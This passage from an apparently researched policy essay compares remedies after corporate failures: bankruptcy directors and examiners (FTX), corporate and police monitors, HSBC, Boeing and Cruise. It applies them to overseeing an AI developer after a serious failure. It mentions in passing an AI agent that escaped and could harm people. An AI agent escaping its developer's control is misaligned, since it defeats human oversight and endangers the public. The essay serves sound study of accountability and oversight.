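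The claims may have been weak, in which case the price was reasonable. But such appointments had become common, as Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel (2023) found in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors*. Among 528 large companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019, the share claiming to have an independent director rose from 3.7% to 48.3%. In about half the cases with such directors, they investigated claims against insiders.

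After adjusting for differences between companies, unsecured creditors recovered 20% less on average when a company had these directors. The raw averages were 28% of what creditors were owed with these directors and 37% without, a gap that could have arisen by chance. Ellias and colleagues acknowledge that companies may appoint such directors when they are in deeper trouble, the same kind of selection that makes trustees look bad. They think the result at least shifts the burden of proof to people who say these directors help. That seems fair, since the companies chose the arrangement and asked courts to trust it.

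One proposed explanation for the lower recoveries is auditioning bias. The directors serve briefly and then need another appointment. Private-equity firms and a few law firms provide much of the work, and they may not rehire someone who has cost a client $1 billion. The most frequently appointed directors had held a median of 13 directorships. This bias could affect recoveries even if no director were corrupt, because owners could keep choosing people who were inclined to settle.

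Time pressure helps the owners as well. At Payless, another shoe retailer, creditors had claims of about $350 million against the private-equity owners. An independent director spent months investigating while the company's bankruptcy loan required it to leave Chapter 11 quickly. The creditors eventually accepted $21 million. An AI developer could similarly use a planned restart date, by telling an outside assessor that further questions would delay the whole company's restart.

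Advocates of bankruptcy directors have a reasonable case too. According to *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2026), they point to expertise that the existing directors often lack. Ellias and colleagues would let companies keep appointing whomever they like, but would have courts treat a director as independent only if an overwhelming majority of the creditors whose money is at risk support the appointment.

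Outside assessors of AI developers face a similar pressure, as METR's worry about future invitations showed. Creditors can vote on a director because the court has a list of who they are and what they are owed, but a vote on assessors would be hard to arrange because no one has a list of the people an AI agent might harm next.

### FTX: a new chief executive and an examiner

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX combined several of these arrangements. It collapsed over eight days in November 2022, after customers learned it might have financial problems and rushed to withdraw their money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control to John J. Ray III, a bankruptcy specialist, who put the FTX companies into Chapter 11. FTX remained a debtor in possession, so no trustee took over, but Ray was new to the company.

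According to Restrepo (2024) in *In re FTX Trading Ltd*, Ray found that FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts and no complete list of its employees. He also found that staff asked for payments in an online chat and supervisors approved them with emojis. Ray said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

Replacing the managers of a well-run company wastes much of what they know. At FTX, much of that knowledge was missing, unreliable or held by people whom nobody could trust. In the small model of delegation, Ray had the outsider's error, but replacing the insiders lost little by comparison because their figures were so poor. Being new was still a disadvantage. At first his team could find and secure only a fraction of the digital assets, partly because the founders didn't identify other assets that they said existed.

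Within weeks, the U.S. Trustee asked the court to appoint an examiner to investigate the old management. The examiner would publish the findings, which might warn people about similar practices elsewhere in the industry, and Ray could concentrate on stabilising the business. FTX and the official committee of its unsecured creditors objected that an examiner would cost the creditors money, repeat work that Ray's team was already doing and put the codes that protected the cryptocurrency at risk.

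The bankruptcy court refused the request for an examiner, partly because it considered Ray "completely independent" of the founders. In January 2024 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reversed that decision. It held that a bankruptcy court must appoint an examiner if the U.S. Trustee or someone with a stake in the case asks and the company has more than $5 million in certain unsecured debts, because the law says the court "shall" do so.

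Restrepo, who wrote the opinion, also explained why Ray's independence wasn't enough. Bankruptcy law gives a debtor in possession most of a trustee's duties, but not the duty to investigate itself. An examiner can have no financial interest in the company, answers only to the court and must make the findings public. Ray's investigation didn't meet those conditions. Employees who had taken part in the fraud might still have been working at FTX, and the company's main bankruptcy lawyers had advised it before the collapse. Temple Law School's *Third Circuit Rules Examiner Mandatory in FTX Bankruptcy* (2024) identifies the law firm as Sullivan & Cromwell and treats its possible conflicts as one of the main subjects for the examiner.

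The bankruptcy court still decides how long an examiner's investigation lasts, what it covers and what it costs. This control addresses much of the worry about waste, and a court could presumably restrict access to dangerous codes too. Even within these limits, an examiner is much more independent than METR's researchers were at OpenAI. But someone has to ask for an examiner, and the government told the appeals court that the U.S. Trustee had done so fewer than ten times in the 2022 fiscal year.

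The examiner came too late to affect much of the repair. Robert Cleary, a former prosecutor, published his first report in May 2024, eighteen months after the collapse. By then a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, and Ray had made most of the important decisions. The appeal caused part of the delay, and the ruling should make such appeals less likely in that circuit. For an AI developer, an examiner would be most useful before the restart, so an appointment that took a year to settle would come too late for the most important decision.

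FTX's customers did unusually well in dollar terms. The repayment plan that the court approved in October 2024 entitled most of them to more than their accounts had been worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy. Ray's work probably contributed a good deal, but cryptocurrency prices and the value of some of FTX's other investments had also risen. One case can't show how much of the recovery was due to skill rather than luck, or whether a trustee would have recovered more.

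### From creditors to the public

Bankruptcy researchers can count what creditors got back. Safety after an AI failure is much harder to measure, because serious failures are rare and a bad repair may go unnoticed for years. Suppose outside leadership would halve a developer's chance of another serious failure in a given year, from 10% to 5%. Most years would pass without a serious failure under either kind of leader, so researchers would need more than 400 company-years under each to detect the difference with ordinary statistical confidence. There are only a handful of frontier developers.

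Creditors can also defend themselves by forming a committee, voting on the plan, objecting in court and refusing to lend more. Companies that stayed under their own managers may have done well largely because of this pressure. OpenAI's investors can apply pressure too, but the people an escaped agent might harm have no committee to represent them and no vote on the company's remediation plan.

Even creditors may oppose an inquiry that the public needs. FTX's creditors' committee opposed the examiner because its members would have paid for an inquiry whose lessons would mostly have benefited other people. The public got an independent report because an official had the job of requesting one and the law required the court to agree. After the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general came closest to that official's role, but they could only ask OpenAI for records or sue, and could not immediately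 require a court to appoint an examiner.

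## Do outside monitors change the companies they watch?

Companies seem to break the law less often while a monitor is watching them but go back to their old habits after the monitor leaves, according to the best study of American corporate monitors. There are few other studies to check it against. Monitors are a milder remedy than bankruptcy trustees because they only check whether managers are keeping their promises to an authority.

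In the United States that authority is often the Justice Department, and companies make the promises to avoid a conviction. Convicting a large company can hurt many people who did nothing wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony *Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose failure after its conviction cost thousands of jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Prosecutors therefore often settle for a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges and drop them later if the company keeps its promises, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges.

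### From the agreement to the monitor's last day

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) explain in *Out of Site, Out of Mind* that a company typically has to admit the facts in such a deal with prosecutors, who could then very likely convict it if it broke its promises. Much of a monitor's influence comes from this threat. Dan Ray, who monitored two companies, says in Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* that both understood they might face a criminal trial if they didn't satisfy him.

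*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out how the department's Criminal Division currently selects monitors. The company proposes three to five candidates within about 20 business days and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one to a committee of officials, which votes. The head of the division reviews the choice, and the Deputy Attorney General's office has to approve it. The target for the whole process is 60 business days.

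Larence found that prosecutors had needed 15 months to appoint one monitor, and had left two other monitor positions empty for more than 17 months, because they struggled to find people with the right experience and no conflict of interest. If a monitor arrived 15 months after an AI failure, the developer would probably have finished its repairs, restarted and moved on to newer models.

The company hires the monitor and pays the fees. The government isn't a party to their contract, although Galeotti now requires a cap on hourly rates, a budget for the whole job and the department's approval of the cost of each phase. The monitor writes a work plan, then visits offices, reads records and interviews staff. Ray met everyone from the chairman to the most junior salespeople, and toured plants on several continents with up to four accountants and lawyers. He wanted to know whether instructions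 from headquarters had reached the salespeople.

Monitors usually report in writing to both the company and the prosecutors. They recommend changes but can't order them. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), the memo on which later policy builds, leaves the company responsible for designing its own reforms. If the company rejects a recommendation, the prosecutors hear its reasons and decide whether the refusal breaks the agreement.

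A monitor may also discover wrongdoing that nobody knew about. Morford favours reporting it directly to the government rather than to the company if it endangers the public, involves senior managers or obstructs justice. METR and Redwood's researchers might have made a similar discovery at OpenAI, but they were not working for any authority.

When the agreement ends, the company's leaders must personally certify, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place. Many agreements also call for the monitor to certify the reforms. Prosecutors can extend the monitorship if the company hasn't kept its promises, or end it early if, for example, the company has left the line of business in which it broke the law.

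### Who the monitor works for

Morford describes a monitor as an independent third party who is not an employee or agent of the company or the government, can't give the company legal advice and isn't responsible to its shareholders. Khanna and Dickinson (2007), in *The Corporate Monitor*, favoured giving monitors some duties to shareholders. This is understandable, because monitors who answer only for preventing violations have no reason to limit how much of the company's money they spend.

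Of 13 companies GAO consulted that had finished a monitorship, eight had concerns about their monitor's cost, scope or work. One, which had a securities fraud case, complained that 20 to 30 lawyers billed it every day and went to meetings unrelated to the agreement, including one for a community service organisation. Total costs ranged from $200,000 to $38.7 million among the eight companies that disclosed them. But nine of the 13 companies that answered GAO's survey thought the monitor's total pay was reasonable for the work.

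Three companies also told Larence that they knew they could take a dispute to the department but were reluctant to because they feared repercussions. Most companies had no contract clause allowing them to dismiss the monitor, and three had a clause that forbade it. The reverse was true at OpenAI, where METR's investigators worried about upsetting the company.

Monitors can still have reasons to be lenient. The company nominates the candidates, so a lawyer who wants to do this work again might try to stay acceptable to other companies. Independent directors who need another bankrupt company to appoint them have a similar incentive. Morford made companies promise not to hire their monitor for at least a year after the job ended. The department later extended this to two years, then three, and returned to two in 2025. Under all of these limits, a monitor could still seek work with the next company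 in trouble.

Monitors' close ties to prosecutors are a further worry. GAO counted 42 monitors, 23 of whom had worked for the Justice Department. Five of the 13 companies thought this could make a monitor less impartial, although none could cite a case where it had. Other companies had wanted a former prosecutor, who would know the law they had broken and presumably what the department expected. Ford and Hess (2009) describe choosing a monitor as a choice between competence and credibility. The conflict could be sharper at an AI developer, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

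### When prosecutors ask for one

Morford's 2008 memo followed an embarrassing appointment. Chris Christie, then the US attorney in New Jersey, had chosen his former boss, former attorney general John Ashcroft, to monitor a maker of artificial hips and knees for a fee that could have reached $52 million. According to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008), the department published its guidance around the time of a congressional hearing on monitors. Morford required a committee to consider each candidate, so that no single prosecutor could choose. He asked prosecutors only to weigh the benefits against the cost and the effect on the business when deciding whether to have a monitor at all.

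Later administrations have changed the emphasis several times. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, head of the Criminal Division, told prosecutors to be more selective about requiring monitors and to keep the monitor's task narrow. In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew any suggestion that the department disfavoured monitors, and in 2022 she gave prosecutors ten factors to consider. A 2023 memo consolidated these changes. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* summarises the department's position as no presumption for or against a monitor.

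Galeotti's May 2025 memo narrowed their use again. He told prosecutors to consider these four things:

- how serious the crime was, and whether a repetition would significantly affect US interests
- whether a regulator can already supervise the company well enough
- how good the company's compliance programme and culture are by the time of the deal, including whether the leaders have changed
- whether the company has tested its new controls, and whether they have been in place long enough to show that they work

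These questions are also worth asking about an AI developer. No American regulator supervises frontier developers closely, which would count in favour of a monitor. A repair that is only a few weeks old would also count in favour of one. A developer that had replaced the responsible executives and hired good outside experts would have a stronger case for operating without a monitor.

The department went further on March 10, 2026. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully will not get a monitor, even if the crime is too serious for prosecutors to drop the case. This gives companies a good reason to come forward and fits Arlen and Kraakman's advice to reward them for it. But a company's honesty about a failure is weak evidence that it can prevent the next one. The policy also requires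 companies to fix what went wrong, and without a monitor, prosecutors will have to judge whether the fix works.

The memos probably matter less than they seem to. The department's Fraud Section imposed five monitors in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One*. Yet official policy was still fairly friendly to monitors in 2023 and 2024. Other parts of the department did appoint monitors in those two years, including at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and at TD Bank.

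Prosecutors can also change their minds after a monitor is appointed. Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* lists Glencore, NatWest and Stericycle among the companies whose monitorships the Justice Department ended early. Guidepost sells monitoring, so it has an interest in the subject. Glencore's monitorship ended only a month early, according to Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears*, and the department kept the monitor at TD Bank at that time. Still, a company that expects a friendlier administration has less reason to make expensive changes now.

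### Do monitored companies break the law less?

GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) reviewed 152 agreements signed since 1993, 48 of which required a monitor, and found that the Justice Department had no measure of whether the agreements worked. GAO knew of one company that prosecutors had taken to court for breaking its agreement, two whose agreements they had extended, and at least two that had committed further crimes after completing theirs. A senior official thought the small number of broken agreements showed that companies were reforming, but it could equally show that prosecutors seldom enforce the agreements.

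Officials also suggested judging the agreements by whether companies carried out the terms. This would be easy to measure, but it would encourage companies to write the required policies and hold the required training without changing how they do business. Similarly, an AI developer could install every monitoring tool in its plan and still ignore the alerts.

Counting repeat offenders is better but difficult. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, uses proxies because the government doesn't measure corporate crime rates. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, concludes that deals with prosecutors "do not prevent corporate recidivism", mainly because many large multinationals have had several of them. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but a bank with 200,000 employees will have more offenders than a small company whatever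 prosecutors do, and the repeat deals don't show how many it would have had without them.

Gallo and colleagues come closest to answering that question for monitors. They collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that public companies signed between 2001 and 2019, about a third of which required a monitor. For each company, they counted later violations of many kinds, including fraud, bribery, pollution and breaches of employment law. They then compared the change in violations at companies with and without a monitor. Suppose both groups started at 10 violations a year, and the monitored companies fell to 7 while the others fell to 9. The estimated effect of the monitor would be the difference of 2, a reduction of about 22% from the 9 violations expected without one.

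Violations fell by 18% to 25% while the monitor was on site, but returned to their pre-agreement level after the monitor left.

Prosecutors may assign monitors to the worst companies, as courts do with bankruptcy trustees. Gallo and colleagues found that monitors were more common where the offence was severe, and less common where the company had reported itself or had more independent directors. They still found the effect when they compared companies whose agreements had similar wording, and when they compared companies with similar governance. They also argue that the assignment of monitors is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends partly on the politics of the administration and the prosecutors handling the case. The rise in violations after the monitors left is harder to explain by selection, because the companies were the same.

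Another possibility is that officials are more lenient with a company that already has a monitor. Gallo and colleagues checked this for environmental inspections and found no sign that inspectors visited monitored companies less often. They also found no evidence of leniency by other regulators, but they tested only one agency directly. The violation count could also understate the real improvement, since a monitor may uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

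A monitor prevents fewer violations than the 8 to 12 that Gallo and colleagues calculate. They base that figure on the average company's 46 violations over the whole period, but the improvement lasted only while the monitor was there. If a company's 46 violations were spread evenly over 19 years and its monitor stayed for three, the monitor would have prevented one or two.

In return, the company paid about 2% of its net income in direct costs. Monitored companies also filed fewer or less valuable patents, and this drop continued after the monitor left. Gallo and colleagues consider the drop a drawback, but some people would welcome a similar one at an AI developer that had been moving too fast for its safety staff.

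These results suggest that the small model of delegation was too optimistic in assuming that a monitor halves the developer's bias and so removes three-quarters of the loss. Suppose instead that a monitor removes only a quarter of the loss, the upper end of the reduction in violations. With the other values unchanged, a monitor is never the best choice. The developer should lead alone when its bias is below about 0.17, and an outsider should take over when it is higher. A monitor is worth having at some level of bias only if its cost is less than a quarter of v, the outsider's expected loss. Violations are a rough stand-in for bad repairs, so this calculation shows only how much the case for monitors depends on their effectiveness.

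Companies kept more of their improved norms when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. Gallo and colleagues measured those norms from what executives said in the unscripted parts of calls with investors, and executives can learn to talk about ethics without doing much about it. But the measure improved while violations were down and slipped back when violations rose again, which suggests that it reflected a real change.

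Almost nothing else has been studied well. Nobody has assigned monitors at random. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of prosecutions that end without a conviction, says there is little evidence on how the different kinds of settlement affect companies later. There seems to be no good study of whether monitors prevent accidents, which are rarer than ordinary violations and often don't involve a crime. There also seems to be none that compares monitors with receivers at similar companies.

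### Police departments with and without a monitor

American police departments provide a second test, with an outcome that is harder to hide. When the Justice Department finds a pattern of misconduct such as excessive force, it can send a technical assistance letter, whose recommendations the police can ignore. It can also seek a consent decree, a binding agreement that a judge enforces. Courts often, but not always, appoint a team to monitor compliance with the decree. A letter is a little like an outside assessor's report, while the decrees show what a promise to an authority achieves with and without a monitor.

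*Going Local* (Goh, 2020) compares deaths caused by police in more than 900 departments between 2000 and 2016. The federal government had intervened in 36 of them. Official figures miss about half of these deaths, so Goh used a database independent researchers compiled from news reports and public records. Deaths fell by 29% in departments that had a consent decree with a monitor, didn't change significantly in those that had a decree without one, and rose by 85% in those that received only a letter.

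This evidence for monitors is weaker than it looks because the groups were small. With 36 departments divided among several kinds of intervention, a few unusual cities could change the result, and "no significant change" may mean only that there were too few cases to detect one. The figure for the letters is also suspicious. Goh suggests that police saw a letter as a light punishment, which might explain why nothing improved, but it hardly explains why deaths rose 85%. More likely, the departments that got letters differed from the others in ways the data don't capture. The George W. Bush administration preferred letters, for instance, so they also came mostly from one period. If such differences could produce that rise, they could also account for some of the 29% fall.

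Goh's results still agree with those of Gallo and colleagues on the main point, that things improved where somebody was checking. The studies don't show whether police departments relapse as companies do, because Goh's summary covers the effect of monitors but not what happened after they left. Consent decrees can also last far longer than corporate monitorships, which may give new habits time to form. The one in Los Angeles ran from 2001 to 2013.

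Police monitors also depend on political support. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to abandon planned consent decrees with Minneapolis and Louisville. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the department considered such decrees expensive micromanagement of local policing.

### HSBC

HSBC's monitorship is one of the best known, but the public has not seen most of what the monitor wrote. In December 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop money laundering and had broken US sanctions. Drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, began work as its monitor in July 2013.

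Cherkasky's report of January 2015 ran to about 1,000 pages. In a short summary for the court, prosecutors wrote that the bank had made progress but was moving too slowly, especially on its culture and compliance technology. Managers in part of its American investment bank had resisted criticism from HSBC's own auditors. Two years later, HSBC told its shareholders that Cherkasky had significant concerns about the pace of reform, had found instances of potential financial crime, and had not certified that the bank had carried out the promised measures.

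The agreement expired on schedule in December 2017, and prosecutors dropped the charges. They could have sought an extension but may have had good reasons not to, since HSBC had spent heavily on compliance and Cherkasky stayed on to report to British and American bank regulators. But prosecuting a bank of that size could have caused wider financial damage, which had already been a reason for offering the deal in 2012. A monitor has less influence if everybody doubts the authority will carry out its threat. A developer whose models much of the economy relied on might be protected in the same way.

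HSBC's record afterwards is mixed. It signed further agreements with US prosecutors, in 2018 over currency trading and in 2019 over tax evasion through its Swiss private bank, but most or all of that conduct came before the monitor arrived. A British case is more damaging because it covers the whole of the monitorship under the American agreement. In December 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses between March 2010 and March 2018 in its automated systems for detecting suspicious payments. Reporters working from leaked documents also found that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, even after its own staff had reported their suspicions to the authorities.

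The fine doesn't prove the monitor failed. Cherkasky had criticised the bank's compliance technology in 2015, so he may well have found the problems that led to the fine. In that case the monitoring worked, but the bank was slow to make repairs. His reports would probably show whether he found those problems.

A customer with an HSBC mortgage asked the court to release the 2015 report, and in January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered a redacted version published. HSBC and the government appealed, arguing that criminals could use the report to find the bank's weak points and that employees would be less frank with monitors if their words might become public. In 2017 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, kept the report sealed for a narrower reason: judges have almost no role in supervising these agreements, so the report wasn't a court document that the public had a right to see.

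The arguments for secrecy have some merit, and similar ones would apply to a report on an AI developer's defences, but they are much better arguments for redacting a report than for withholding all of it. OpenAI's outside investigators published their findings with redactions, even though they had no legal power to do so. A critic quoted in the Daily Journal called monitors' reports "entirely a black box". Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor who has written extensively about monitors, argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public should at least learn how monitorships turn out.

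Brandon Garrett, in *Too Big to Jail* (2014), wanted judges to take a larger part in supervising the agreements. With that role, the Second Circuit might have seen the HSBC report differently. Most of the judges GAO consulted had not held a hearing on the agreements before them, and the people it interviewed, including judges, mentioned more drawbacks to greater court involvement, such as a lack of time, than benefits. Publishing a summary would require much less work from judges. If prosecutors had to say what the monitor had found and which recommendations the company had refused, they would also have to explain why they were letting the company go.

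## What happened when technology and aircraft companies led their own repairs?

Boeing, Cruise, Facebook and Microsoft each led their own repairs after a serious failure, while outsiders with varying powers watched. The companies fixed most of the faults that outsiders tested themselves, but problems could last for years where outsiders relied on the company's own account. These companies are better comparisons for an AI developer than a bank or a shoe retailer because they knew far more about their products than the people checking them did. Microsoft's offence concerned competition rather than safety, but the outsiders watching it could read its source code.

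### Boeing's aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) includes a history of MCAS that Boeing has admitted is true. The system originally worked only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights don't normally make. Boeing later extended it to almost the plane's whole speed range. It told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who judged whether the plane was airworthy about the change, but not the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted that group to accept a few hours of computer-based training, because simulator sessions would have made the plane more expensive for airlines.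 In November 2016, one of Boeing's pilots discovered the change while flying a simulator, and he and a colleague concealed it from the training group.

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after several other countries had done so. Boeing designed the repair and at first hoped the plane would fly again within months. In June, FAA pilots testing the new software in a simulator found another fault, which could have made it hard to recover from a dive. In December, the head of the FAA told Boeing that its schedule was unrealistic. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. MCAS now compares two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down, and pilots must train in a simulator. MCAS has not caused another crash since the repair.

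Boeing led this repair throughout, but the FAA could veto the plane's return to service. Dessein's finding that a veto usually makes things worse doesn't seem to apply here, probably because the FAA could test the software instead of relying on Boeing's advice. Without the veto, Boeing would probably have tried to fly much sooner, perhaps with the June fault still unfixed.

The case shows that a regulator can check a repair to one system under worldwide scrutiny, when the plane is grounded until the regulator is satisfied. But the FAA had also approved the original plane, so the case isn't evidence that it is generally a good judge of Boeing's work.

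### Boeing's factories

Reform inside the company went much worse. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* set the fine at $243.6 million, Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning, a fine that only equals the savings is too small to deter misconduct unless the company is certain to be caught. But the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, so the company still had a financial reason to avoid another disaster.

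Prosecutors decided Boeing didn't need a monitor. They reasoned that only a few employees had taken part, that senior managers hadn't helped them, and that other staff had told different FAA officials about the change to MCAS. Boeing had also begun its own reforms. It had set up a board safety committee, made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units, and put the pilots who dealt with the FAA under closer supervision. It promised to report to prosecutors on its progress.

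Officials had trusted Boeing's promises before. In a settlement over earlier quality problems, the FAA (2015) accepted a smaller payment because Boeing had made or planned improvements. It also agreed that voluntary action by companies served safety best. In 2021 the FAA made Boeing pay $5.4 million for failing to keep some of those promises.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Federal accident investigators found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had made the record that would have prompted an inspection.

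In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The department credits Boeing with better rules on how its staff communicate with regulators, which dealt directly with the original fraud. But it says Boeing hadn't sufficiently extended its anti-fraud programme to the factories, whose records Boeing relies on when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is safe. Boeing's own risk assessments between 2021 and 2023 had identified work done out of sequence as a danger, yet senior executives prioritised moving planes through the factory. The company also received hundreds of reports of workers improperly signing off work. It responded with training and reminders but did too little to find out whether those measures worked. These are the department's conclusions, and Boeing has not admitted them.

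Boeing had mostly fixed the problem that prosecutors described in 2021, which was that two pilots had misled the FAA. Supervising such pilots more closely is a sensible remedy for that problem, but it is far from enough if the pilots were under pressure to protect a sales plan and factory staff were under similar pressure to keep planes moving. The prosecutors shared responsibility for the inadequate repair, because they described the problem so narrowly that closer supervision looked sufficient.

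It is far from clear that a monitor would have prevented the panel failure, since one assigned to check Boeing's honesty with the FAA might never have inspected door panels. The FAA did have authority over the factories, but the numerous formal and informal actions it had taken since 2019 over Boeing's handling of removed parts had not solved the problem. After the accident, the FAA grounded similar planes for inspection and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month.

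### The argument over Boeing's monitor

The victims' families had wanted a monitor from early on. Nicodemus (2023) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor refused their request because he had no authority to add conditions to the 2021 agreement.

After the breach, the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a plea deal that would have put Boeing on probation for three years and required it to retain an independent monitor. Experts on corporate behaviour told Fortune (2024) that the deal's lasting effect on safety could depend on how much power the monitor had. The families wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. They argued that prosecutors had already overseen Boeing for three years and had failed. The prosecutors replied that they had long experience of overseeing companies.

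O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 for two reasons, according to the *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. First, a clause committed prosecutors to "diversity and inclusion" in choosing the monitor, and O'Connor feared that they would take race into account, although they said they would choose on merit. Second, the court would have had only a small role. Boeing would have had to retain a monitor as a condition of its probation, but it could have ignored the monitor's advice on fraud without violating that probation.

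In May 2025 prosecutors signed a new agreement with Boeing and asked the court to dismiss the charge. This left the families with less oversight of Boeing than the rejected deal would have provided.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal, rejected | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks Boeing's reforms | Boeing, reporting to prosecutors | An independent monitor | Boeing, with a compliance consultant |
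| Who chooses the outsider | No outsider | Prosecutors, after Boeing had struck out up to one of six candidates | Boeing, with prosecutors' approval |
| Must Boeing follow the advice? | No outsider to give it | Not as a condition of probation | No, but it must give prosecutors its reasons |
| Length | Three years | Three years | Two years, with a possible third |

The consultant helps Boeing assess its own programme and observes Boeing's tests of itself. The 2025 agreement bars the consultant from any substantive review of Boeing's engineering or manufacturing, leaving that to the FAA. The consultant must write at least two reports, which stay secret unless both sides agree to publish them, the law requires it, or prosecutors think disclosure would help them do their job. The consultant still has some power, and can go straight to prosecutors about suspected crimes or if Boeing withholds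 information.

Prosecutors defended the change on the grounds that Boeing had improved and that the FAA was supervising it more closely. O'Connor was not persuaded, and wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement "does not even pretend" to meet the need for an independent monitor. He also said that the rejected deal had given Boeing a veto over the choice of monitor, which somewhat overstates its right to strike one of six names. He dismissed the charge anyway, because the law didn't let him substitute his own view of the public interest for the prosecutors'. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, an appeals court turned down the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to reconsider in May.

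O'Connor could reject a weak monitor but could not appoint a stronger one. After he rejected one, a new administration that was less keen on monitors chose a kind of settlement he had little power to block. A court with such limited powers might do better to accept an imperfect monitor and press for changes later.

### Cruise

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), lost its permission to operate within weeks of an accident in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise says this happened because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. She survived with serious injuries.

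Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They planned to play the full video of the accident, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing it properly. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to rely on the video. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Before the end of the month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information.

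Cruise and GM then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). They still couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team had seen that evening, according to another article in Fortune (2024).

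Quinn Emanuel blamed its client's poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said that Cruise had misunderstood what officials needed to know. Cruise published the report, which was 195 pages long according to Smart Cities Dive, in January 2024. A filing by Cruise (2024) shows that a judge at the state's Public Utilities Commission had already told the company to attach the report to its request for a settlement, so keeping it private would have been difficult. Publication didn't guarantee that many people would read it. The blogger Dan Luu read five news stories about the report and suspected that four were by writers who hadn't opened it.

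The lawyers were gentler on whether Cruise had intended to mislead, the question with the greatest legal consequences. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports their conclusion, which was only that the evidence they had seen didn't prove such an intention. Ten months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report that left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. Companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove the lawyers wrong. But a firm working for Cruise was poorly placed to settle the question, however thorough it was about everything else.

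The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Cruise paid $500,000 to prosecutors, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, about $2.1 million in total. The suspension mattered far more, because Cruise could not carry driverless passengers in California until it had satisfied the regulator.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior leaders and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it began driving again outside California, with people behind the wheel. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

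So nobody found out whether the reformed Cruise would have been safe. Its closure isn't evidence that the repair failed, since GM might have given up on such an expensive business anyway. Nor does it show that the suspension was too harsh, though other AI companies may well remember that a rival was candid with its investigators and still shut down.

### Facebook's assessors

Facebook had an outside assessor for years before its best-known privacy scandal. In 2012 it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about what it kept private. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, with the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

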